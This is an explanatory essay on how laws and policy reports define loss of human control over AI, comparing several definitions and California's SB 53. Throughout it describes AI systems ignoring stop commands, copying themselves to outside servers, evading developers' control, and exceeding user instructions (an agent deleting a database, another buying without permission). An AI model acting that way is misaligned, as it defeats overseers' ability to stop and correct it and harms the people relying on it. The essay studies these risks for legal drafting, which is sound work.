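# Defining loss of human control over AI systems in legal texts

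## What does a legal definition of loss of control have to do?

Loss of control, in the law and policy of artificial intelligence (AI), is the event or state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Legislators and treaty drafters have begun to write the idea into statutes, bills and draft agreements, but they define it differently. Some set a threshold number of people killed, others consider what people can still do about the system, and a few refer to a threat to "humanity" without saying how many people that means. The choice matters because someone will have to compare the definition with a set of facts to decide whether a duty, power or penalty applies. Lawyers call the condition that makes it apply the trigger.

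### One phrase, five uses

In a hypothetical case, an AI system being tested copies itself from its developer's computers to a rented server abroad and runs there for six hours. It ignores two commands to stop. Engineers then persuade the hosting company to cut the power, and nobody is harmed. Whether it makes sense to say the developer lost control depends on the legal consequences of saying so.

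If developers must report any incident that meets the definition of loss of control, a definition that is somewhat too broad does little harm. The developer's staff write up some incidents that may prove trivial, and an official files the reports. A definition that is too narrow is worse, because the agency never hears about some near misses. Drafters can therefore err on the side of breadth, as long as trivial reports don't become so numerous that officials overlook the serious ones.

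An emergency power to order a shutdown leaves much less room for error. A mistaken order might cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the system, while a delay might let the copies spread until they can't be recalled. The official has to decide in the third hour of the escape, before any inquiry, so the definition has to rest on facts she can check immediately.

If a prohibition carries prison terms, engineers need to know before they build or run a system whether doing so is a crime. Courts may also refuse to read such a law broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a principle of interpretation under which a statute creates criminal liability only if it does so unequivocally. The drafter of a criminal prohibition should prefer a definition that misses some guilty people to one that catches innocent ones.

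A civil liability law can be worded more loosely, because the judge examines the facts months later, with server logs and expert witnesses, and a mistake only moves money from one party to another. The invented case gives rise to hardly any civil claim, except perhaps one by the hosting company for its server time. A treaty preamble can be the vaguest, because it states the parties' reasons and creates no duty by itself. Governments can therefore sign it with different ideas of what "loss of control" covers, although a tribunal may later consult it when interpreting the articles that follow.

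Wording that suits one of these jobs can therefore fail badly in another, and drafters often borrow wording. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an Aspen Digital handbook on legal definitions of AI, traces the main definitions to their origins and finds that drafters reuse them whole or with light changes, even in laws with very different goals. It starts from the premise that no single definition of AI is correct. The choice of definition affects who falls within the law and how an agency can enforce it.

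Its chapter on SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, gives an example. The legislature defined those models by the computing power developers use to train and later modify them. That definition covers a handful of rich companies, but it may leave out small models distilled from large ones, even if the small models are dangerous. The chapter's author also expects disputes over loose phrases such as a "broad data set".

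Cavello and colleagues also argue that careful definition has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. They conclude that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies, which goes too far because a statute can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Where a statute doesn't, judges now decide what an unclear phrase means.

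### Event, risk and capability

Drafters can make the legal trigger for loss of control an event, a risk, or a capability. The event is that people have lost control of a system, and investigators can establish afterwards when it happened. The risk is the chance that this will happen, which somebody has to estimate and which may be high even when nothing has gone wrong. The capability is the system's ability to escape or resist control, whether or not it ever does, and engineers can try to test for it before release.

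Capability, risk and actual loss-of-control events don't always occur together. In the invented case, there was an event, or something close to one, but the system may have been quite ordinary and have escaped only because someone left a password where it could find it. A far more capable system may pose little risk while it is kept on a sealed computer with no network connection. Risk depends on the surroundings and safeguards as well as the system, so a company can quickly change the risk without changing the model.

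Each legal use tends to rely on one of the three concepts of event, capability and risk. Reporting duties and civil liability mostly need an event, though a cautious legislator may want risks reported too. A prohibition on building dangerous systems has already failed if the event occurs, so it needs to be based on a capability or a measurable proxy for one. An official with a shutdown power needs to be able to act when an event is under way or when there is a risk of one imminently. Preambles usually refer to risk.

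Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, proposes a way to translate a risk into criteria an inspector can check. He argues that policy makers should name the risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by the main causes of that risk, rather than by the term "AI". A cause could be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting physically on the world. The method is limited by how well people understand these causes, and they understand how facial recognition does harm much better than how a system might escape control.

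### Vague terms and borderline cases

A vague term has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the word "child" to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and generality, which people confuse with it. "Child" is ambiguous because it has more than one sense. A gift in a will "to my children" goes to offspring who may be sixty years old, while a ban on children in factories concerns the young. The word is also general because it covers both girls and boys. It is vague because, without a stated age, it is unclear whether the factory ban covers a seventeen-year-old worker.

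"Loss of control" has all three features. It is ambiguous because "control" can mean legal authority, as when a shareholder controls a company, or practical command, as when a driver controls a car. The developer in the invented case kept its legal authority but lost practical command for six hours. The phrase is general because it covers both a system that escapes to another server and one that stays where it is but does not follow its operators' commands. It is vague because it has borderline cases, such as a system that obeys nine stop commands out of ten.

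A drafter removes ambiguity by choosing one meaning of a term, and generality causes problems only if the things covered deserve different treatment. Vagueness is harder to deal with. A legislature can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" by enacting that definition, which an ordinary speaker cannot do just by intending it. But the line will then look arbitrary to anyone who falls just on the wrong side of it.

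People can also resolve some borderline cases by finding out more. A mother unsure whether her son counts as obese can calculate his body mass index, and engineers unsure whether a system ignored a command or never received it can check the logs. Other cases can't be settled by any further evidence. The engineers may have every log and still disagree about whether six hours of disobedience amounts to loss of control.

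Lawyers usually illustrate this with an example from the legal philosopher Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. An ordinary car belongs to the rule's core of settled meaning, while bicycles, roller skates and toy cars lie in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word "vehicle" neither obviously applies nor is obviously ruled out. The English courts decided a real case of this kind in *Garner v Burr*, reported in 1951. The law forbade using a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres, and Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor.

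Drafters can foresee many borderline cases. Anyone who writes a rule requiring headlights after dark knows that its application at dusk will be unclear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes this foreseeable vagueness from open texture, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's name for the possibility that even a precise term will become vague when something unforeseen happens. Schauer's example, borrowed from J.L. Austin, is a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, which would make it unclear whether a statute protecting goldfinches applied to it. AI may produce unusually many cases of this kind. A rule that depends on whether operators have "switched off" a system seems precise while the system runs on one machine, but becomes vague when copies of it are running on an unknown number of computers.

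### Rules, standards and bad fit

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which sets a limit in advance, from a standard, which states an aim and leaves the limit to whoever applies it. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on careless driving is a standard. Another standard was a Montana law, cited by Schauer, that required only that a driver's speed be "reasonable" and "prudent". Highway law needs both rules and standards, because no single measurement can cover every form of bad driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law and language notes that legislators who want flexibility choose evaluative words such as "careless", and rarely everyday vague ones such as "very fast". Evaluative words require drivers and judges to decide how much care one person owes another.

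A rule might define loss of control as an AI system continuing to run for sixty minutes after a stop command, while a standard might require "effective human oversight". The rule is easier to apply, but it can be wrong in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases the law has no reason to regulate, such as a harmless weather simulation that takes ninety minutes to finish and save its work. It is under-inclusive if it misses cases the law is meant to cover, such as a system that stops ten minutes after the command but does great damage in that time. Making the rule more precise fixes neither problem, because a precise rule can still cover the wrong cases.

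The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, gave a more everyday example of a rule that fits its purpose badly. A rule against sleeping in a railway station is meant to stop people living there, but it catches a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train and would miss a man who moves in with his furniture and stays awake. The word "sleeping" is clear in both cases.

Existing definitions of AI suggest that drafters often write definitions that cover too much or too little. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, examined one hundred legal and policy definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and concluded that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would treat a sundial as AI. Schuett found that definitions requiring a system to achieve its goals are both too broad and too narrow. They include harmless game-playing programs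 but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. Drafters could easily make similar mistakes when defining loss of control. The wording "acts contrary to its operator's instructions" would cover every chatbot that misreads a request, while "no human being can stop it by any means" would exclude a system that did a week's damage before somebody stopped it.

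### The sorites argument, and why a judge must answer

Vagueness also gives rise to an old puzzle, the sorites argument (from the Greek for "heap"). As *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) presents it, a million grains of sand make a heap and "heap" has no sharp boundary, so it seems to follow that one grain makes a heap. The same reasoning works on words that drafters use. For example, a statute might treat control as lost once an AI system has harmed "many people".

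1. Ten million people are many people.
2. For any number *n* greater than one, if *n* people are many people, then *n* − 1 people are many people.
3. Therefore one person is many people.

The first premise is plainly true. The second looks true, since it is hard to believe that subtracting one person could turn many people into not many. But applying the second premise 9,999,999 times leads to the false conclusion that one person is many, so the statute would apply to a single injury. The argument also works in the other direction. If one person is not many and adding one person never makes the difference, then ten million people are not many either, and the statute would never apply.

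The obvious reply is to reject the second premise, which in standard logic means accepting that for some exact number *n*, *n* people are many and *n* − 1 are not. Some philosophers accept this and hold that the line exists but nobody can know where it is; others would rather revise the logic. Replacing a descriptive word with an evaluative standard does not remove the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a careless-driving law that covers bald tyres. The same argument would show that nobody can break the law by driving on bald tyres, because a new tyre is not bald and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. No theory of careful driving, however good, will distinguish a tyre from one with a single molecule less rubber.

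A philosopher may decline to answer a borderline case, and perhaps should, since on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who discover that they are arguing over one ought to suspend judgement. A judge has to decide, because if she refuses to rule, the prosecutor gets no conviction or the claimant gets no money, and the other side wins. Hart observed that facts do not come labelled, and that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether a rule's words cover the case.

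In *Garner v Burr*, two courts had to decide whether a chicken coop on iron wheels was a vehicle, and they disagreed. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they thought it was not. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, because Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. Neither court needed a general theory of vehicles, and the appeal court's ruling on what the word meant in that Act gave later courts a precedent.

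This was hard on Burr, who learned that his coop was a vehicle only after he had towed it. Legal philosophers still disagree about whether he was already guilty before the court ruled. Ronald Dworkin thought the law almost always contains a right answer for the judge to find. Hart thought the judge in such a case has discretion, and so imposes a burden that the defendant did not definitely have when he acted. How far a constitution permits this is a separate question, and it is pressing when the penalty is prison.

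Schuett lists practicability among his requirements for a legal definition: people should be able to apply it with little effort, using the information they typically have. This matters for loss of control because the first person to apply the definition after an AI system escapes will usually be an employee with a reporting deadline or an official considering a shutdown order, rather than a judge. The official may have to decide within hours, with no precedent and little information, such as a record of two ignored commands and the address of a server abroad.

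## Where do the main policy definitions of loss of control differ?

The main policy definitions of loss of control differ on who has to lose control, what they lose control of, how much of it they have to lose, and whether they could get it back. Large groups of experts negotiated two of these definitions, and researchers who thought those two inadequate wrote several others.

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. A company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions) to tidy its customer database. At two o'clock an employee sees that the agent is rearranging the wrong records and sends a stop command. The command arrives, but the agent carries on and ignores several more. At 2.40 an engineer cuts the power to the server, which he could have done at any time, and the agent stops. It has made no copies of itself and hurt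 nobody. Restoring the records from a backup costs the company $10,000.

### Can people get control back?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The 2025 edition defined loss of control scenarios as ones in which such systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps the first part but requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Papers from 2025 quote the old wording, so a drafter who copies the definition from one of them will get the older test.

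Whether a path is clear depends partly on what people know. Engineers who can't tell where a system is running have no clear path to stopping it, even if stopping it would take five minutes once they found the server. The cost of recovery doesn't depend on their knowledge in the same way. A government that could stop a system by cutting off electricity to half the country has a clear path, but a ruinous one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the old wording left open whether such a case counted as loss of control. The new wording includes it, but introduces another vague term, since a recovery that costs $50 million might bankrupt a start-up and be a tiny part of a national budget.

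The database agent falls outside both versions. The engineer had a clear path to the power switch, and using it was cheap.

The 2026 edition is not quite consistent about whether the cost of recovery belongs in the definition. Its summary includes that cost in the definition of all loss of control scenarios. A few paragraphs later, Bengio and colleagues explain that scenarios vary in severity and that they will concentrate on the "particularly severe" ones, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. That implies there are milder scenarios in which regaining control would be easier. A legislator who copies the summary's definition turns what may have been a choice of topic into a legal condition. On either reading, the report separates loss of control from today's ordinary misbehaviour, in which a system produces something its user didn't want.

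Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording because, on his reading, it covers only catastrophic and existential risks. He uses its distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery to decide what governments should prepare. If recovery would be extremely costly, they need a plan for containing the system, but if it would be impossible, no plan will help and they have to act beforehand. For example, they could fit power stations with physical shutdown switches that only people can operate, which might make an otherwise impossible recovery merely costly.

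He also divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial loss, a system works against the people trying to stop it, and they have to escalate as it adapts. In an accidental loss, nothing resists them. For example, several automated systems might compete for resources too fast for anyone to intervene. An automatic circuit-breaker, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, may be enough to stop them.

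But the words of the definition don't limit it to catastrophes. Suppose a general-purpose AI system is running a space probe that has stopped responding to radio commands and is drifting away from the Sun. If nobody can regain control of it, it meets the definition even though it threatens nobody. Gruetzemacher partly concedes the point in a footnote, noting that permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. A drafter who wants to cover only disasters has to add words about harm.

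### How much control do people have to lose?

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers have to assess and reduce. It describes this as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could later regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the full passage, which adds that such risks may emerge from deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals and several other sources. Because the passage says "may", a loss of control doesn't have to involve any of these sources to meet the definition.

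The word "or" is harder to interpret. It makes more sense to read the definition as covering the loss of any one of the three abilities. But someone who has lost the ability to read or write can usually do neither, so the definition could also be read as requiring the loss of all three. That would make it a poor safety rule, because it would exclude a model that nobody could shut down as long as its developer could still modify it.

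On that reading, the database agent plausibly counts as a loss of control. The power switch worked throughout, so people could have shut the agent down, but for 40 minutes the employee could not direct it. Whether she had lost the ability to direct it *reliably* is a matter of degree, and the Code sets no threshold for how often a model must obey.

Stix and colleagues accept that the Code, taken literally, covers incidents that have already happened. One coding system wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking, although its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code was meant to include such incidents. Their first reason is that research on loss of control describes much bigger events, but this is weak evidence because people who write scenarios have little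 reason to describe trivial ones. Their second reason is much stronger and is the kind a court would recognise. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and it says elsewhere that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

The 40 minutes still matter under the Code, which is about risks and not incidents. A model that ignores stop commands at one company may ignore them at the thousands of others that use it. Its developer would have to consider that when assessing the risk, even if it was sure the incident itself was too small to count as loss of control.

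### Apollo Research's three bands

Stix and colleagues proposed replacing the single line between control and its loss with three bands. They had first looked for a usable definition in other industries and in writing on AI. Other industries were little help, because "loss of control" can mean leaving the intended flight path in aviation, losing radioactive material in the nuclear industry, and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. Writers on AI disagreed even on how capable the system had to be. Some had superintelligent systems in mind, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell required only a "sufficiently capable machine".

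The team then reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Of these scenarios, they kept the 40 that could reasonably fall under at least one of four existing definitions, including the EU Code's and the one in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They then narrowed the list to the 12 whose economic cost they could estimate, either from published figures for similar disasters or by a rough calculation of their own. Four were about human extinction, two about engineered pandemics and two about disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

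They plotted the twelve on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. Repairing the damage afterwards is a separate matter. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both, arguing that a disaster costs more if it hurts more people and if it lasts longer. Since the costs varied enormously, they put them on a logarithmic scale:

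score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

An event that costs $1 scores 0, and one that costs $550 trillion, the top of the range, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

The lowest band, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically before people take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

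The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security identified the gravest threats to the country. The department treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation to about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The line between Bounded and Strict is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Stix and colleagues found no accepted figure for this and drew the line for illustration only. Of the twelve scenarios, eight fell in Bounded, four in Strict and none in Deviation. They concluded that Deviation is not really loss of control and kept the phrase for the other two bands.

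The database agent, at $10,000, scores 27 and is a Deviation.

The lower line of $1.4 billion is harder to defend than the bands. The least expensive of the twelve scenarios cost $30 billion, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. The risk assessment also used a different threshold, $100 million, for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power station, the damage would therefore be well over the threshold for a national-level event of that kind, but the taxonomy would still class the event as only a Deviation.

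Because both axes use the same estimate, the graph also can't show an event that is severe but easy to interrupt. For example, an agent might corrupt a bank's records, do $2 billion of damage in a minute, and stop at the first command. The event would score 63 for severity, which is fair, but also 63 for persistence, even though it was easy to stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but think they are close enough for the scenarios plotted.

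They also acknowledge other limits. None of the boundaries is exact. Economic cost may not be the best proxy, and they suggest that others might try measures of health or wellbeing. Extinction may be over-represented because its economic cost is unusually easy to estimate. An event can begin in one band and cascade into the next, and people may be unable to say when they lost control, particularly before any damage appears. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the organisation's summary of the work, describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". It nevertheless recommends that instruments referring to loss of control distinguish the three degrees, because they call for different legal obligations. To follow this recommendation, a legislature would need more precise boundaries than the taxonomy provides.

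For a drafter, though, the most important feature is that severity starts from the number of people affected. Converting that number into dollars still leaves a count threshold, a line set by the number of victims or the amount of money lost. The taxonomy therefore mostly grades the harm that follows a loss of control, rather than the loss itself. If the runaway space probe was worth $100 million, its loss would score 54 and count as a Deviation, even though nobody could ever regain control of it.

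### What do people lose control of?

The International AI Safety Report's definition uses the word "control" twice without explaining it. The EU Code's definition is clearer because it names actions people can try to take, namely directing, modifying and shutting down. But it covers only a *model*, the trained software within an AI product. An agent is a larger system that combines a model with instructions, tools and access to other computers. During those 40 minutes, the developer of the model behind the database agent might easily have modified it or withdrawn it from sale, even though the customer's employee couldn't stop the system built on it.

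Barrett and colleagues take a more general description of what is under control from safety engineering. They draw on System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a method that engineers in safety-critical industries have used for decades, and its technique for finding hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). These methods treat a workplace or a machine as a loop in which a controller issues instructions, an actuator carries them out on some process, and a sensor reports the results to the controller. The controller is meant to keep the process within limits called safety constraints, and control is lost if the process goes outside them.

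To use STPA on the database, an analyst would first list the losses the company wants to prevent, such as corrupted records, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. She would then draw the control loop, with the employee as controller, the stop command as actuator, the agent as the process and the activity log as sensor. Next she would identify instructions that would be dangerous if given late, wrongly or not at all, and work out how that might happen. For instance, the log might refresh only every half hour, so the employee would learn of a mistake long after the agent made it, even though nothing in the loop is broken. Barrett and colleagues value STPA for finding such hazards, since an AI system can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to an accident. An AI system can also be the controller, with people or machines as the process.

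If the company's constraints required the agent to halt within five seconds of a stop command, the company lost control at five seconds past two. No other definition gives such an exact answer. But the company chose the constraint, and a careless company that set no constraints would have none to breach. A legislature taking this approach would have to write the constraints into the law or give a regulator the power to approve them. The method is also largely untried on the systems that worry legislators most. Barrett and colleagues worked through a simple loop and left systems with many agents, systems that improve themselves, and systems with no particular controller for later work. They regard its use on artificial superintelligence as an open question.

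On this engineering view, loss of control is a hazard, a state that may lead to harm but isn't harm itself. Barrett and colleagues also report a different view, which they attribute to the researcher Francesca Gomez, that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm that people should be spared whatever happens next. If that is right, the 40 minutes did some harm, which a definition that requires injuries or costs would leave out.

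In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most of this debate focuses on the wrong thing. They say that people ultimately care about getting what they want, and that controlling machines is only a means to that, much as a great harvest won't feed a farmer who cannot cook. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". Excluding foregone conclusions means that a person who wants the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise when it happens.

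They list four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much like the one engineers describe. People must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which is called requisite variety; a fire brigade with one engine lacks it if two buildings are burning. Finally, the goals of the different people and subsystems involved must be aligned enough not to defeat one another. If any of the four requirements isn't met, people can lose some control.

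Loss of control therefore comes in degrees and requires neither superintelligence nor a rebellious machine. If a bank's fraud software wrongly freezes a family's account and the family can't pay the rent, the family has lost some control over its life, even though the bank fully controls the software. Chin and colleagues say that losses of control in their sense have been possible for a long time. They also think humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Treating control as a matter of degree weakens some critics' objection that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it, since people with partial control can still lose what they have.

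Chin and colleagues also hold that control exists at different levels. In the database case, the employee wanted the agent to stop at two o'clock but did not manage to stop it for another 40 minutes. The company's larger goal was to have accurate customer records, and because it had a backup, it never lost the ability to achieve that goal. So there was a slight loss of control at a low level and none higher up. This is a good description, but it would be far too broad as a reporting trigger. Companies would have to report every occasion on which software stopped somebody achieving a goal, including when a bank card was frozen.

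### Who has to lose it?

The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only systems that are outside *anyone's* control. If a thief steals a model and it follows his instructions, the definition doesn't apply, because somebody is in control even though the developer isn't. A drafter may want this exclusion, since theft and misuse call for different laws than loss of control does. The EU Code refers to "humans" without saying which, so it is unclear whether the thief's control would count.

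Other definitions are more specific. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that it is lost when "a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". Under IST's wording, whether control of the database agent was lost depends on who the operator is, because the employee at the keyboard could not constrain the agent but the engineer near the power switch could.

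Uuk and colleagues build their definition on four kinds of control distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter. This is dangerous, and it can't be complete because no system can obey the order "disobey my orders". Under implicit control, the system interprets orders with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders but does what it believes people would approve of. Yampolskiy thought full delegation amounts to loss of control. Uuk and colleagues count a failure of implicit or intention-based control as loss of control, and leave out explicit and delegated control.

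An agent that continues after a stop command has failed on any sensible interpretation of the command. But the definition depends on what developers can reliably do, and a single failure at a customer's office is weak evidence of that. The definition also refers to prediction, but being unable to predict a system doesn't by itself mean losing control of it. The developer of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but she still has control if she can end the game whenever she likes.

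The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may stop because they trust the system too much or fear that competitors who delegate more will overtake them. The decisions they delegate then become too complex or opaque for them to supervise.

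*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen inside an organisation. As agents prove useful, their operators check the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. Detecting this kind of loss would require monitoring the operators as well as the software. In a passive version of the database case, the employee stopped reading the log months ago, and the agent has been rearranging the wrong records ever since. Nobody has sent it a command, so it has not disobeyed one.

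A footnote in the 2026 report limits its section on loss of control to the active kind. The definition has no such limit, and a system that nobody supervises any more could well be "outside of anyone's control". A drafter who copies the definition without the footnote may therefore cover passive loss by accident. She will then have trouble saying when the loss occurred, because no single day of inattention causes it.

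### The verdicts on the 40-minute case

| Definition | Who loses control | Of what | How much | Does recovery matter? | Is the 40-minute case a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | All of it | Yes: no clear path | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | General-purpose AI systems | All of it | Yes: extremely costly or impossible | No |
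| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | A model | Reliable direction, modification or shutdown | No | Arguably, if read literally; no, if only systemic events count |
| Stix and colleagues | Not specified | An AI system and the harm it starts | Enough to cause about $1.4 billion of damage | Yes, as persistence | No: a Deviation |
| Barrett and colleagues (STAMP/STPA) | The controller in the loop | A process with safety constraints | Enough to breach a constraint | No | Yes, if a constraint required a prompt stop |
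| Chin and colleagues | Any person or group with goals | Their own goals | Any amount | It affects the degree | Yes, slightly, for the employee |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers | A system's behaviour | Reliable prediction or steering | No | Unclear from one incident |
| IST | A human operator | Undesired outcomes | The ability to prevent or constrain them | Not specified | No, if the engineer is an operator |

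Some of these answers change with the circumstances, even if the agent behaves the same way. Suppose the only way to stop the agent is to cut a power supply that its server shares with a hospital's intensive care unit. Regaining control is now extremely costly, so the case moves towards loss of control under the 2026 report. Its status under the EU Code doesn't change, because the employee's ability to direct the agent is the same as before. Or suppose the agent ignored the employee because a hacker had told it to. Somebody was then in control throughout, so both editions of the report would exclude the case, however much harm cutting the power would do. Under IST's wording, the hacker makes no difference unless he also counts as an operator.

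Disagreement about definitions can also look like disagreement about facts. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident of loss of control. They treat a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business as an example of how loss of control could emerge. A coding agent given a routine bug to fix had deleted and rebuilt a live system, which put a service out of action for thirteen hours. Under the account by Chin and colleagues, the outage would already be some degree of loss of control, for the engineers who wanted a small repair and for customers who wanted the service to work.

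The definitions also differ in how soon they can be applied. Five minutes after her first command, the employee knows that the agent has received an order and ignored it. That is enough to apply a constraint on stopping time, and to start arguing about whether the EU Code's definition is met. To apply the 2026 report, she would need to know what it would cost to stop the agent, which she could find out by asking the engineer. Apollo's bands depend on the total damage, which she can't know until the agent has stopped and somebody has checked the records.

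## How do the laws in force and the main reporting bills word it?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none uses any of these policy definitions. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to report a loss of control that injures somebody, but it doesn't define the phrase. New York and Illinois copied California's wording into laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act uses other terms to set out its duties. Of three bills before the US Congress, two define a "loss-of-control scenario" at length, and the third would require developers to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody.

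A hypothetical accident shows why the wording matters. A frontier model (one of the most powerful general-purpose AI models) runs the robots in a warehouse. A supervisor orders the model to stop one robot, but the model keeps running it for ninety seconds. She then presses the emergency button, which works at once and would have worked at any time. By then the robot has broken a worker's arm.

### Catastrophic risk in California

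SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines two terms that bear on loss of control, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.

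The definition of catastrophic risk is one long sentence with five conditions.

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. Something a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or the damaged and lost property would come to over $1 billion.
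4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, a frontier model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

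The legislature nested these five conditions instead of joining them with "and", but a risk still has to meet all of them. Neither evading control nor the number of victims is enough by itself.

Suppose a frontier model controls the chlorine at a city's waterworks, follows every instruction, and miscalculates a dose that puts sixty people in intensive care. That is enough victims, but the risk of such an accident isn't a catastrophic risk, because the model hasn't helped anyone make a weapon, done anything like a crime or evaded anybody's control. A model that copies itself to a rented server, ignores its developer's commands and spends a month mining cryptocurrency has evaded control, but the only loss is the cost of the server. The developer would still have to ask whether another escape could foreseeably contribute to 51 deaths, because the definition concerns risks and doesn't require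 actual victims.

Some published summaries obscure this structure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, gives the count correctly but introduces the three behaviours with the words "This includes scenarios such as", which turns a closed list into a set of examples. A reader could conclude that the waterworks accident qualifies because of its sixty victims, or that evading control qualifies without any victims. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly keeps the statute's structure, in which the behaviours are conditions on the incident.

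In the statute, "arising from a single incident" comes straight after the words about property, with no comma, and American courts often apply a trailing phrase only to the words immediately before it. A lawyer might therefore argue that the single incident and the three behaviours limit only the property damage, so that any foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths counts. This argument is weak because it would mean that the legislature regulated mass deaths from any cause to which a model contributed, but regulated property losses only if the model behaved in one of three ways. The federal FRONTIER Act reuses the sentence with a comma before "arising", which makes it clearer that the phrase limits both deaths and property damage.

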